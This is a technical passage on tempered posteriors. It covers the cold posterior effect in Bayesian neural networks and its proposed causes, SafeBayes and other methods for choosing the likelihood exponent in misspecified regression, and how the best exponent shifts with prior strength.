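Cooling can also help without augmentation when the test data differ from the training data. Izmailov and colleagues found that their Bayesian networks performed poorly on corrupted test images, sometimes worse than a single ordinary network, and that lowering the temperature made them considerably more robust to noise.

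### When several labelers must agree

Aitchison blames the likelihood for a different reason. The usual likelihood treats each label as one person's judgment of a randomly chosen picture, but the makers of image benchmarks throw out ambiguous pictures. For ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, several people had to agree before an image went in. The students who labeled CIFAR-10 were told that wrongly including an image was worse than leaving one out.

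Suppose S people label each image independently, and each gives image x the label y with probability p(y | x, θ), where θ stands for the network's parameters. The image enters the dataset only if all S agree. The probability that they all choose y is

p(y | x, θ) × … × p(y | x, θ) = p(y | x, θ)^S.

The probability that the image turned up in the first place doesn't depend on θ, so it drops out when we rescale the posterior. For a dataset of n such images,

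posterior ∝ prior × p(y₁ | x₁, θ)^S × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, θ)^S.

This is a tempered posterior with exponent S, or temperature T = 1/S. If ten people had to agree, Bayes' rule itself would give T = 1/10.

The likelihood of a labeled image should include the probability that the image entered the dataset, because its inclusion is evidence about θ. With S = 3, parameters that give an image 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog imply that three people will agree 73% of the time, while parameters that give it 0.6 and 0.4 imply only 28%. The image's presence in the dataset therefore favors the first setting by 2.6 to 1, before anyone looks at the label. Once we know that the three people agreed, the probability of the label is p(y | x, θ)^S divided by the sum of the same expression over all labels. That sum is the probability of agreement, so multiplying the two gives a likelihood of p(y | x, θ)^S.

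In practice, the derivation doesn't fix the temperature at exactly 1/S. A complete likelihood would also contain a factor for every rejected image, equal to the probability that the labelers disagreed about it. These factors would favor parameters that are uncertain about ambiguous images, but they can't be included because the rejected images are no longer available. In artificial data, where Aitchison had all the information, T = 1 was best with the full likelihood. With the standard procedure, the best exponent rose roughly in line with S.

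Aitchison then tested the idea on real data from Galaxy Zoo, in which about 50 volunteers classified each galaxy image. He took a random set of 12,500 images and another set of the 12,500 with the strongest agreement among volunteers, and used 2,500 of each for training. Cooling cut the test error to about a third of its original value on the high-agreement set, but changed it by only about 20% on the random set. Some effect on the random set doesn't contradict his idea, because he expects the effect of cooling to have other causes as well.

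The second test used CIFAR-10H, for which about 50 people labeled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Aitchison trained on these images and tested on the original training set. Cooling helped a great deal with one label per image and far less with all 50. Agreement among the labelers weakens this evidence. They all agreed on nearly half of the images, where using 50 identical labels is the same calculation as raising the likelihood to the power 50, so much of the need for cooling would have gone away whatever had caused it. Aitchison acknowledges the similarity but replies that it supports his point, because Bayes' rule requires using all the labels one has.

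In the third test he replaced some of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. As the noise increased, cooling helped less and then hurt. The effect therefore depends on clean labels, but agreement among labelers may not be the reason, because any model that assumes more label noise than there is would behave the same way.

The results on CIFAR-10 without augmentation are harder to explain this way. The images are just as carefully selected, yet both Izmailov and colleagues and Nabarro and colleagues found little or no effect.

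### Models that expect too much label noise

A simpler version of the idea doesn't need a theory of how people built the dataset. If two people label the same clear photograph from CIFAR-10, their labels will almost always match. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) argue in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* that common priors for Bayesian networks imply much more disagreement. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the labels that would remain however much data one collected.

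In a two-class model with one typical setting of the prior, they calculated that a second label would differ from the first with probability 2% at T = 1 and about 0.4% at T = 0.01. They also reproduced the cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that describes a network with infinitely many units per layer.

Their clearest evidence comes from a regression problem with known noise. They generated 100 points whose noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, then fitted a model that assumed 1, 0.1 or 0.01.

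| Assumed noise | True noise | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | below 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | above 1 |

Whether to sharpen or flatten therefore depends on the direction of the error. In their version of the regression, however, cooling shrinks the predicted noise as well as the uncertainty about the function. Cooling the posterior over a network's parameters leaves each network's own predictions unchanged, so their version is closer to sharpening outputs.

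Kapoor and colleagues (2022) connected this explanation to data augmentation. The usual procedure undercounts the training data, according to the summary of their work in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024). If an image has eight variants, averaging their log-probabilities gives each variant only an eighth of the weight of a labeled example. This softens the likelihood, which makes the labels seem noisier than they are, and a cold posterior restores the missing weight. Undercounting would explain why cooling helps most with augmentation, although Nabarro and colleagues' results imply that it is not the only problem.

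In a regression model, practitioners can correct such an error by changing the noise setting. The standard classification likelihood has no such setting, so they change the temperature instead.

### Why the effect implies underfitting

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* proves that the effect, whatever its cause, can arise only if the ordinary posterior underfits. Underfitting here means that some other posterior has a lower loss on both the training data and new data.

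The main step is the covariance rule from earlier, applied to parameter settings instead of outputs. Let ℓ(θ) be the log-likelihood that a parameter setting gives the training data. As the exponent η on the likelihood rises, the average of ℓ over the posterior changes at the rate

d(average ℓ) / dη = variance of ℓ(θ) under the posterior.

A variance can't be negative, so sharpening always improves the average fit to the training data. Under the cold posterior effect, raising the exponent slightly also improves predictions on new data. Training loss and test loss then both fall, which is the definition of underfitting.

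This rules out the explanation that cooling works by preventing overfitting, but it doesn't explain why the posterior underfits. The thesis shows that the effect can occur in linear regression with exact calculations, so it doesn't require faulty sampling. A wrong prior caused it in one example and a wrong likelihood in another. A different wrong likelihood caused overfitting instead, and the best exponent was then below one, as in the regression problems that safe-Bayes methods address.

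The thesis also answers the complaint that a likelihood raised to a power is not a likelihood, because its values no longer add up to 1 over the possible labels. For each image, let C(θ) be the sum of p(y | x, θ)^η over all labels y. Then

p(y | x, θ)^η = [p(y | x, θ)^η / C(θ)] × C(θ).

The part in brackets is the network's output distribution after sharpening, which is a proper distribution over labels. The remaining factor can go into the prior. The tempered posterior is therefore an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different model, whose likelihood is sharper and whose prior favors networks that make confident predictions on the training images.

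With two classes and η = 5, a network that assigns probability 0.9 to one class gets a factor of 0.59 for that image, and one that assigns 0.5 to both gets 0.06. The new prior thus favors the confident network by more than nine to one for each such image, even if its most probable class is wrong, because the label affects only the likelihood.

The algebra is the same as in Aitchison's model with η = S. Aitchison interprets C(θ) as the probability that the labelers agree, while the thesis treats it as part of the prior. Aitchison's interpretation explains where the exponent comes from if people filtered the data by agreement. The thesis's interpretation applies to any dataset but gives no reason to choose a particular exponent.

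### Can a better prior replace cooling?

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior was the problem. They drew random parameter settings from the usual Gaussian prior and examined the untrained networks' predictions. A typical network put nearly all images into the same few classes, which is implausible for photographs. Making the prior wider or narrower did not remove the effect.

Marek and colleagues found that adjusting the prior's width fails because a wider prior makes untrained networks more confident but hardly changes their confidence after training. At T = 1, the trained networks had low confidence at every width. With a cold posterior, trained networks could reach 99% confidence even when networks drawn from the prior gave the ten classes almost equal probability.

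Two findings suggest that the prior contributes to the benefit of sharpening. Marek and colleagues report that Noci and colleagues (2021) found a larger benefit when they trained on fewer images, which gives the prior more influence relative to the data. Wenzel and colleagues found that the benefit grew as they made simple networks deeper or wider. However, *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* argues that larger networks should reduce the benefit because they can fit the data better, so the influence of network size remains unsettled.

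Improving the prior doesn't always reduce the benefit of cooling, either. Nabarro and colleagues cite work by Fortuin and colleagues in which a prior that linked neighboring parts of an image filter made a ResNet more accurate but increased the benefit of cooling.

Marek and colleagues therefore designed a prior that rewards confidence directly. For each training image, the logarithm of their DirClip prior adds

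(c − 1) × Σ max(log p_k, v),

where p_k is the network's probability for class k, c is a setting below 1, and v is a cutoff such as −10. Because c − 1 is negative, the prior favors networks that give some classes very small probabilities. Kapoor and colleagues had tried the same idea without a cutoff. The prior then grows without limit as any probability approaches zero, and no valid posterior exists.

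With augmentation and T = 1, this prior raised the training accuracy of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 from 88% to 99%. Test accuracy rose from 89% to almost 94%, nearly as high as with a cold posterior. Strong versions of the prior were hard to use because they pushed a network further toward whatever class it already favored, right or wrong. When the network started from random parameters, its accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing. Marek and colleagues avoided this by starting from a network that already classified every training image correctly.

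Cooling is therefore not necessary for high accuracy on CIFAR-10. But the experiment doesn't show what was wrong with the original prior, because the new prior builds in the confidence that cooling adds. Marek and colleagues make this connection explicit with a second prior, proportional to the network's highest class probability raised to the power 1/T − 1. When the most probable class is the recorded label, multiplying this prior by the ordinary likelihood gives exactly the cold likelihood. They could not sample from the resulting posterior in practice, so cooling remains the easier way to get nearly the same result.

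*Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) tested lower temperatures in reinforcement learning, with no human labelers and no data augmentation. Its Bayesian networks learned to predict how much future reward each action in a game would bring. Lower temperatures still gave higher scores on four simple arcade games, including the one used to tune the other settings at T = 1. Both the prior and the likelihood were visibly wrong. The trained parameters had far more extreme values than a bell-shaped prior expects, and the prediction errors failed a statistical test for the distribution that the likelihood assumed. A prior with heavier tails, which allows more extreme values, improved performance.

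### Approximations that are too uncertain where it matters

Many Bayesian neural networks approximate the posterior instead of sampling it. Mean-field variational inference does this with a separate bell curve for each parameter, adjusting the curves to match the posterior as closely as possible. This ignores correlations between parameters and usually makes each parameter look more certain than it is, so one would expect the approximation to need a higher temperature.

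Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that the opposite can hold for predictions. An example is a linear model with two inputs and one weight for each. Each weight has a prior variance of 1, and the measurements have a noise variance of 1. All ten training points lie at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), so they provide a lot of information about the sum of the two weights and none about their difference. Direct calculation gives the following variances, excluding measurement noise.

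| Quantity | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | T that makes them equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each weight | 0.52 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| Prediction at (1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Prediction at (1, −1) | 2.00 | 0.18 | 11 |

The approximation gives each weight too little variance but gives predictions at (1, 1), where the training data lie, too much. It can't represent how an error in one weight offsets an error in the other. Cooling to about T = 0.5 corrects predictions at (1, 1) but makes predictions at (1, −1) even more overconfident. With 1,000 identical input features instead of two, the best temperature for data like the training data would be about 0.001.

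Odgers and colleagues show that in linear regression with a prior equally wide in every direction, the mean-field variance, averaged over the training inputs, is never below the exact variance. On real regression datasets, temperatures below 1 brought the approximation closest to the exact predictions for data similar to the training data. Test points unlike the training data needed higher temperatures, often above 1. Their theory assumes a correct model and no augmentation, so cooling in that setting corrects only the approximation error.

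For neural networks, they offer only preliminary evidence. After training on the same data, a network with layers of 512 units was more uncertain than one with layers of 16. The result may explain why many variational studies found cooling helpful, including some that reduced the weight of the term that holds the approximation near the prior to 0.00001. It does not explain Wenzel and colleagues' experiments, which sampled the posterior without assuming that the parameters were independent.

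### When the prediction itself should be sharper

Aitchison's model also has a consequence for outputs. If the test images went through the same selection as the training images, the correct prediction from a given parameter setting is

p(y | x, θ)^S / Σ p(y′ | x, θ)^S,

where the sum runs over all labels y′. This is the network's output distribution sharpened with α = S. If a single labeler would call an image a cat with probability 0.8 and a dog with probability 0.2, three labelers who agree will have said cat 98.5% of the time. The sharpened prediction is the accurate one for images that survived the selection. For an unselected image with one labeler, the right prediction is still 0.8.

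Standard experiments on cold posteriors test on selected images but don't sharpen the prediction to account for the selection, so part of the benefit of cooling may come from making up for the missing sharpening. In Aitchison's experiment on artificial data with four labelers, the best temperature was well below 1 in the standard test. When he scored predictions with the correct likelihood and included the rejected inputs, the best temperature stayed near 1, although training still ignored the selection. Because he changed both things at once, the result doesn't show how much the sharper prediction mattered. The missing sharpening could explain cooling's gains in accuracy only if it applies to each network's prediction before averaging, because sharpening the averaged prediction can't change which class comes first.

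The same reasoning applies to language models. Suppose we draw α independent texts from a model, where α is any whole number, and keep the result only when all of them are identical. The kept texts follow exactly the power distribution with exponent α, so sharpening is the right way to predict outputs selected by this kind of agreement.

That justifies sharpening only in narrow cases. Web text has not passed any such test, so the best prediction of what people write there uses α = 1. Labelers can also agree on a wrong answer. If each of three labelers independently makes the same mistake with probability 0.6, and otherwise gives the right answer, a unanimous label will be wrong 77% of the time. The sharpened distribution predicts that label correctly but gives high probability to a false answer, like a chess model that has learned a blunder many players share.

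The experiments on cold posteriors provide even less support for low decoding temperatures. They average over many parameter settings, whereas a chatbot normally runs on one, so it has no distribution over parameters to sharpen. Nabarro and colleagues add that the curation account predicts the effect only for classifiers trained on data from which ambiguous examples were removed. They say the effect is absent in language modeling, but the experiment they cite tested classification of film reviews.

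Even where people did filter the answers by agreement, an extra exponent may be a mistake. A network trained normally on the filtered answers learns how often each label occurs among them, and that distribution is already sharpened. Sharpening it again would make the network overconfident.

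## Safe-Bayes regression, where the remedy is an exponent below one

A cold posterior can help when the ordinary posterior fits the data too loosely. In regression, the ordinary posterior can instead fit the data too closely, and the remedy is then to raise the likelihood to a power η below one. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a simple example, in which the problem comes from data points that are too easy to predict, and proposes SafeBayes, a method for choosing η from the data.

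### Why easy points do damage

A fair coin toss determines how each data point is generated. After heads, the input x is a random number between −1 and 1, and the output y is noise with mean zero. After tails, x and y are both zero. The best prediction is therefore zero for every input.

The model treats y as a polynomial in x of degree at most 50, plus Gaussian noise with the same variance at every x. The true curve, the flat line y = 0, is one of these polynomials, so the model is wrong only about the noise. After 100 points, about half of them at the origin and therefore exactly on the true curve, standard Bayes (η = 1) predicted a curve that was far from zero at most inputs. SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. Standard Bayes also predicted well when Grünwald and van Ommen left out the points at the origin, so including those accurate points had made its predictions worse.

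The shared noise variance explains how. For a given curve, the log-likelihood at the best-fitting noise variance is

−(n/2) log(mean squared residual) + a term that is the same for every curve,

where n is the number of points and a residual is the distance between a point and the curve. Suppose a wiggly polynomial passes through the origin and follows the 50 noisy points so closely that its squared residuals there are a tenth of the flat line's. On those 50 points alone, its log-likelihood is higher by 25 × log 10, or about 58. Adding 50 points at the origin doubles n but leaves the ratio of the residuals unchanged, so the advantage grows to 115. The extra points contain no information about the curve away from zero, but they double the reward for overfitting there.

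An exponent of η = 0.5 brings the advantage back to 58, which is consistent with the value of about 0.4 that SafeBayes selects. Sharpening would make the problem worse. At η = 2 the advantage is 230, the same as if there were 100 more easy points. As η goes to infinity, the prediction approaches the best-fitting polynomial, which overfitted even more than standard Bayes in Grünwald and van Ommen's example.

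### How bad curves combine into a good forecast

Standard Bayes has a guarantee that seems to rule this failure out. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability density that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. Even if the model is wrong, the expected total log-loss of the Bayesian prediction exceeds that of the best single distribution in the model by only a small amount, which here grows like the logarithm of n. For a single curve with noise variance σ²,

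expected log-loss = (expected squared error) / (2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²),

so a curve with nearly the best log-loss also has nearly the best squared error. The formula doesn't apply to the Bayesian prediction, however, because that prediction averages many curves and may not resemble any of them.

If the noisy points have variance 1, the best single distribution is the flat line with a noise variance of 0.5, the average over easy and noisy points. We can compare it with a posterior spread over curves that all pass through the origin and have a noise variance of 0.05. At every other input, the heights of these curves follow a normal distribution with variance 0.45, centered 0.71 away from the correct value of zero.

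| Forecast | Log-loss, easy point | Log-loss, noisy point | Average log-loss | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 0.57 | 1.57 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| Average over the curves | −0.58 | 2.07 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| One curve drawn at random | −0.58 | 18.92 | 9.17 | 0.98 |

(Log-loss can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1.)

The averaged forecast has a lower log-loss than the flat line, although its squared error is 50% higher. Its variance is very small at the origin, where the curves agree, and suitably larger elsewhere, where they disagree. No single curve in the model can vary its uncertainty this way, because each has the same noise variance everywhere. The polynomial example shows the same pattern after 50 points, with a predictive variance far below the flat line's at x = 0.

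Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a forecast with lower log-loss can encode the data in fewer bits. It would be almost impossible if the model and prior were right. If one distribution in the model generated the data, the ratio of the Bayesian density to that distribution's density would have an expected value of 1. The ratio is never negative, so the probability that it reaches e^K, a lead of K units of log-loss, would be at most e^(−K). In a related experiment, the Bayesian forecast led the best single distribution by more than 30 units after about 90 points. If the model and prior had been right, a lead that large would have had a probability below one in ten trillion.

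### The SafeBayes algorithm

One could try to choose η by the total log-loss of the Bayesian forecasts, predicting each point from the earlier ones. This is a standard method, closely related to choosing the setting under which the data are most probable. It tends to pick an η close to 1 here, because hypercompression earns a good score. SafeBayes replaces the loss of the averaged forecast with the average loss of the individual parameter settings:

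1. List candidate values of η. The main experiments used 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on down to 1/256, each about 0.79 times the one before.
2. For one candidate, compute the posterior from the first i − 1 points, with the likelihood raised to the power η.
3. Compute the log-loss of each parameter setting on point i, and average these losses over the posterior.
4. Repeat for every point in order and add up the averages.
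5. Do the same for the other candidates and choose the η with the lowest total, or the largest such η if there is a tie.

Suppose two parameter settings have equal weight, and one gives the next outcome a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. Their averaged forecast is 0.5, which has a log-loss of 0.69, but the average of their separate log-losses is 1.20. If both settings had given 0.5, the two scores would be equal. The SafeBayes score therefore penalizes a posterior whose parameter settings disagree about the next outcome. In the table above, it gives the curves a loss of 9.17 instead of 0.75, so they no longer have a lower loss than the flat line.

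A very small η also scores badly, because the data then have little effect on the posterior. SafeBayes searches for a value between these extremes. In the main experiment with a wrong model, the gap between the two scores rose sharply at about η = 0.5, and SafeBayes selected a value near 0.4 in most runs.

A variant of SafeBayes scores only the forecast made with the posterior's mean parameters. If the noise variance is fixed, this means choosing η by squared error on each new point. For the original version, Grünwald proved in 2012 that an average of the successive posteriors concentrates on the best distribution in the model. The proof requires a limit on how much the densities under two parameter settings can differ. Gaussian noise violates this limit, so the evidence for SafeBayes in these regressions is experimental.

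### Results under correct and incorrect models

The main experiments replaced the polynomial terms with up to 50 or 100 independent random inputs. Only the first four affected the output, each with a coefficient of 0.1. In the correct-model version, the noise variance was 1/40 at every point. In the other version, half the points were exactly zero and the rest had a noise variance of 1/20, so the average variance was still 1/40.

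When the model was correct, standard Bayes did very well, and raising the limit from 50 to 100 inputs made almost no difference. When the model was wrong, the squared error of standard Bayes over the first 100 points averaged about three times that of the best available prediction. Standard Bayes also chose models with too many inputs and underestimated its errors. It eventually recovered, but it needed much more data with 100 inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover with an unlimited number of inputs. They haven't proved this for regression, but Grünwald and Langford had proved a similar result for a more artificial classification problem.

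SafeBayes performed slightly worse than standard Bayes when the model was correct and far better when it was wrong. It needed about twice as many points under the wrong model as under the correct one to reach the same squared error. That is about the best one could expect, since half of the points under the wrong model carry almost no information.

In a second set of experiments, which used a single model containing all 50 inputs, SafeBayes had lower squared error than standard Bayes even when the model was correct. This happened because the coefficients' variance under the prior was about 1,000 times their actual variance. When Grünwald and van Ommen drew the true coefficients from the prior, standard Bayes did at least as well as SafeBayes. SafeBayes still usually chose an η of 1/2 or 1/4, but it performed only slightly worse as a result.

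Further tests support the hypercompression explanation. Choosing η by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each point from all the others, worked with squared error but failed badly with log-loss. Standard Bayes predicted well with the noise variance fixed well above its best value, which prevents the model from becoming too confident at the easy points. The problem was smaller when the easy points had a little noise. One commonly recommended prior also avoided the problem, but not with a larger share of easy points.

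They describe their data as "evilly chosen", and anyone who plotted the polynomial example would notice the many points at the origin. It is an open question how often real data cause the same failure.

### Choosing η for reliable intervals

SafeBayes is designed to predict well from within the model, but a statistician may care more about whether a 95% interval for a parameter contains the best value in 95% of repeated datasets. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) compares SafeBayes with three other methods by this standard. Two of them match a property of the posterior to a reference, one using the information gained from the data and the other using the spread of a resampling procedure. The third, generalized posterior calibration, resamples the observed dataset and adjusts η until the intervals from the new datasets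 contain the original best-fitting value 95% of the time.

A simple case shows what they are looking for. Suppose an analyst estimates a mean from n measurements and assumes a standard deviation of σ when the true one is σ\*. With a flat prior, the posterior variance is σ²/(ηn), while the sample mean really varies by σ\*²/n. These match when

η = (σ / σ\*)².

If the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one, the right exponent is 0.25. Standard Bayes would give intervals half as wide as they should be, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the true mean only 67% of the time. If the true standard deviation is half the assumed one, the same rule gives an exponent of 4, which means sharpening. SafeBayes can't choose it because it considers only exponents up to 1.

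All four methods worked when the misspecification was mild. In linear regressions where the noise varied strongly with one input, only generalized posterior calibration kept its coverage near 95%. The others often gave intervals that were too narrow, especially with 100 data points. The four methods' estimates were about equally accurate, though. These regressions had only four coefficients, which limited the overfitting that SafeBayes was designed to prevent.

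Wu and Martin estimated the threshold improvement in a medical measurement at which patients are equally likely to say that a treatment helped or didn't help. Their model assumed a standard S-shaped curve, but the true curve had a different shape. When the misspecification was severe, all four methods had poor coverage. Changing the exponent could not fix this, because even the model's best parameter value gave the wrong threshold. When Wu and Martin replaced the likelihood with a loss that targeted the threshold directly, calibration reached 95% coverage, but SafeBayes gave too large an η and its intervals were too narrow.

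### A check that cannot see the exponent

In 2024, Zafar and Nicholls proposed choosing η with a posterior predictive check, which compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. They compute how often simulated data have a lower log-likelihood than the real data, then choose the smallest η for which this proportion is at least 10%. The method gave promising results on a complex model of how word meanings change, but Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, proved that the method cannot work in one of the most common settings, linear regression with Gaussian noise and a standard uninformative prior.

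If the noise variance is known and the prior is flat, η changes the width of the posterior but not its mean. The check evaluates the real data at that mean, so their log-likelihood is the same for every η. It evaluates each simulated dataset at the parameters that generated it, so that log-likelihood depends only on the simulated noise, which η doesn't affect. The method therefore either accepts every candidate η and returns the smallest, or rejects them all.

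If the noise variance is unknown, the data cancel out of the formula, and the result depends only on η, the number of data points and the number of coefficients. The choice of η is therefore fixed before anyone collects data, and it is usually the smallest candidate. In simulations with 80 points and three coefficients, the method chose η = 0.1. The resulting 90% prediction intervals contained 97% to 99% of new outcomes and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from η = 1.

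The result does not cover informative priors or other kinds of noise, so it does not contradict the findings on word meanings. Le recommends calculating in advance whether the check could reject any candidate and, if it could not, using held-out data or calibration.

### Why predictions stop depending on η

As with the coin after 1,000 tosses, the exponent has almost no effect on many models' predictions once there are enough data. If a mean has a flat prior and the noise variance is σ², the variance of the prediction for a new measurement is

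σ² × (1 + 1/(ηn)).

With ten measurements, lowering η from 1 to 0.25 raises the predictive variance from 1.10σ² to 1.40σ². With 1,000, it rises from 1.001σ² to 1.004σ². The interval for the mean doubles in width at any sample size, so the exponent can still affect conclusions about parameters when the sample is large enough that it barely changes predictions.

The general theorem by McLatchie and colleagues requires posterior concentration, a fixed range for η, and predictions that change only slightly when the parameters change slightly near their best value. The result also holds if η falls toward zero slowly enough that ηn still grows without limit.

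Le's simulations show why ηn has to be large. At η = 0.1, the 80 points count as only eight, which is very few for estimating three coefficients and a noise variance. In Grünwald and van Ommen's example, the posterior keeps spreading over many wiggly curves instead of concentrating near the flat line. Once there is enough data for standard Bayes to recover, the exponent should matter much less. The amount needed depends on the model, and in their experiments it grew with the number of inputs.

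η is also hard to choose by predictive accuracy, because predictions are insensitive to it. When McLatchie and colleagues chose η by leave-one-out cross-validation with log-loss, using small samples from a correct model, they mostly got either zero, which ignores the data, or infinity, which ignores the prior. The predictions between these extremes were too similar for the scores to separate reliably.

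Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, followed this behavior up to 5,000 data points. Their regression had three inputs, and the misspecified model omitted an important one. SafeBayes and cross-validation with squared error both settled near a constant η. Cross-validation with log-loss instead gave an η that shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n under the misspecified model. Under the correct model, about half of its η values were effectively infinite and the rest shrank toward zero.

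The first result probably arises because the fitted model assumed a noise variance of 1, while leaving out the input raised the actual variance to 2. An exponent can widen the predictions only by keeping the coefficients uncertain, as if there were just a few data points. This requires ηn to stay small as n grows, so η has to shrink like 1/n. Estimating the noise variance would be a better solution.

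Such small exponents also damage the posterior itself. Ray and colleagues prove that the posterior approaches the usual bell curve around the best-fitting parameters only if η shrinks more slowly than 1/n. The posterior mean has its usual large-sample behavior only if η shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. This second condition is stricter because the prior shifts the mean by an amount proportional to 1/(ηn), which must be small relative to the sampling error of about 1/√n. With 10,000 data points, the data have the weight of only one observation when η is 1/n and 100 when η is 1/√n.

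They also tested the methods on the wages of 28,155 American men in 1988, using one fuller model and two that left out a relevant term. SafeBayes chose an exponent η close to 1 for all three models, while cross-validation with log-loss always chose an effectively infinite one. In this dataset, leaving out a relevant term did not cause the kind of failure that calls for a small η.

A large held-out dataset can make the exponent η easier to estimate when the training set is small. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Lee, Liu and Nicholls, 2025) keeps the training data fixed and lets the held-out set grow, whereas McLatchie and colleagues let the training data grow. Lee and colleagues score each held-out point separately if the goal is prediction and all the points jointly if the goal is to estimate parameters, and the two scores can favor different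 exponents. When the parameter is a mean, for example, the average of many held-out points is almost exactly the true mean, so the joint score is higher for a posterior that gives this value high density.

### From below one to above one as the prior gets stronger

Both directions of correction can arise in a single model if only the prior changes. Suppose an analyst estimates many separate effects that are centered on zero and have variance t², using a prior centered on zero with variance v. For effects and noise that follow bell curves, the exponent on the likelihood that gives the lowest average squared error is

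η = t² / v.

If the true variance is 0.01 and the prior variance is 1, the prior is too wide to hold the estimates near zero, and the best η is 0.01. If the prior variance is 0.001, the prior pulls the estimates too close to zero, and the best η is 10. The first case matches the direction of Grünwald and van Ommen's result with 50 inputs, where the prior was also too wide and SafeBayes beat standard Bayes under a correct model.

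The shift also occurs when the exponent covers the whole posterior, as in the cold posteriors of Bayesian neural networks. The exponent then can't change the balance between the prior and the data, so the most probable parameter setting stays the same and only the spread around it changes. Tulinski, Cocco and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Spherical Boltzmann machines*, using a model simple enough to solve on paper. A Boltzmann machine assigns an energy to every possible data point and makes points with low energy more probable. In the spherical version, all data points lie on a very high-dimensional sphere.

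Tulinski and colleagues generated two data points from one such machine, fitted a second machine to them and averaged its predictions over its posterior. They judged these predictions by their KL divergence from the first machine's distribution. With a weak prior, the best exponent was below one, because averaging over many different parameter settings improved the predictions. With a stronger prior, it was above one, and in some cases using only the single most probable setting was best. A stronger pattern in the data-generating machine also raised the best exponent. The calculations use standard statistical physics methods rather than rigorous proofs, but simulations of finite systems agreed with them.

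They then looked for the same shift in Bayesian generative adversarial networks, where one network generates samples, another classifies samples as real or generated, and the final output averages over many parameter settings. The target was a two-dimensional bell curve. They tried five exponents from 0.1 to 10 and four priors, with standard deviations from 0.3 (strongest) to 10 (weakest). The best exponent was 0.3 for the three weaker priors and 3 for the strongest.

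That ranking used a divergence that penalizes samples where the target is improbable. With the opposite divergence, which penalizes missing parts of the target, an exponent above one was already best at a prior standard deviation of 1. The best exponent therefore depends on the divergence as well as the prior. Because the target was simple and the exponents were widely spaced, the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the shift than for any particular value.

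A stronger prior can also make it useful to sharpen a model's outputs. For a fixed set of parameters, a small increase in the output exponent α above 1 improves the average log-likelihood of real data if

(average log-likelihood of real data) > (average log-likelihood of the model's own samples).

In other words, the model spreads its probability too widely. GPT-2 Large did this in Holtzman and colleagues' tests, where its ordinary samples had a higher perplexity than human text. Tulinski and colleagues deliberately increased this spread in models of protein sequences by strengthening the penalty on large parameters. A strong penalty shrinks the interactions the model learns between parts of a protein, and sharpening scales them back up. For one protein family, the output exponent that best reproduced the correlations in real sequences rose from about 1 under a weak penalty to 1.5 under the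 strongest.
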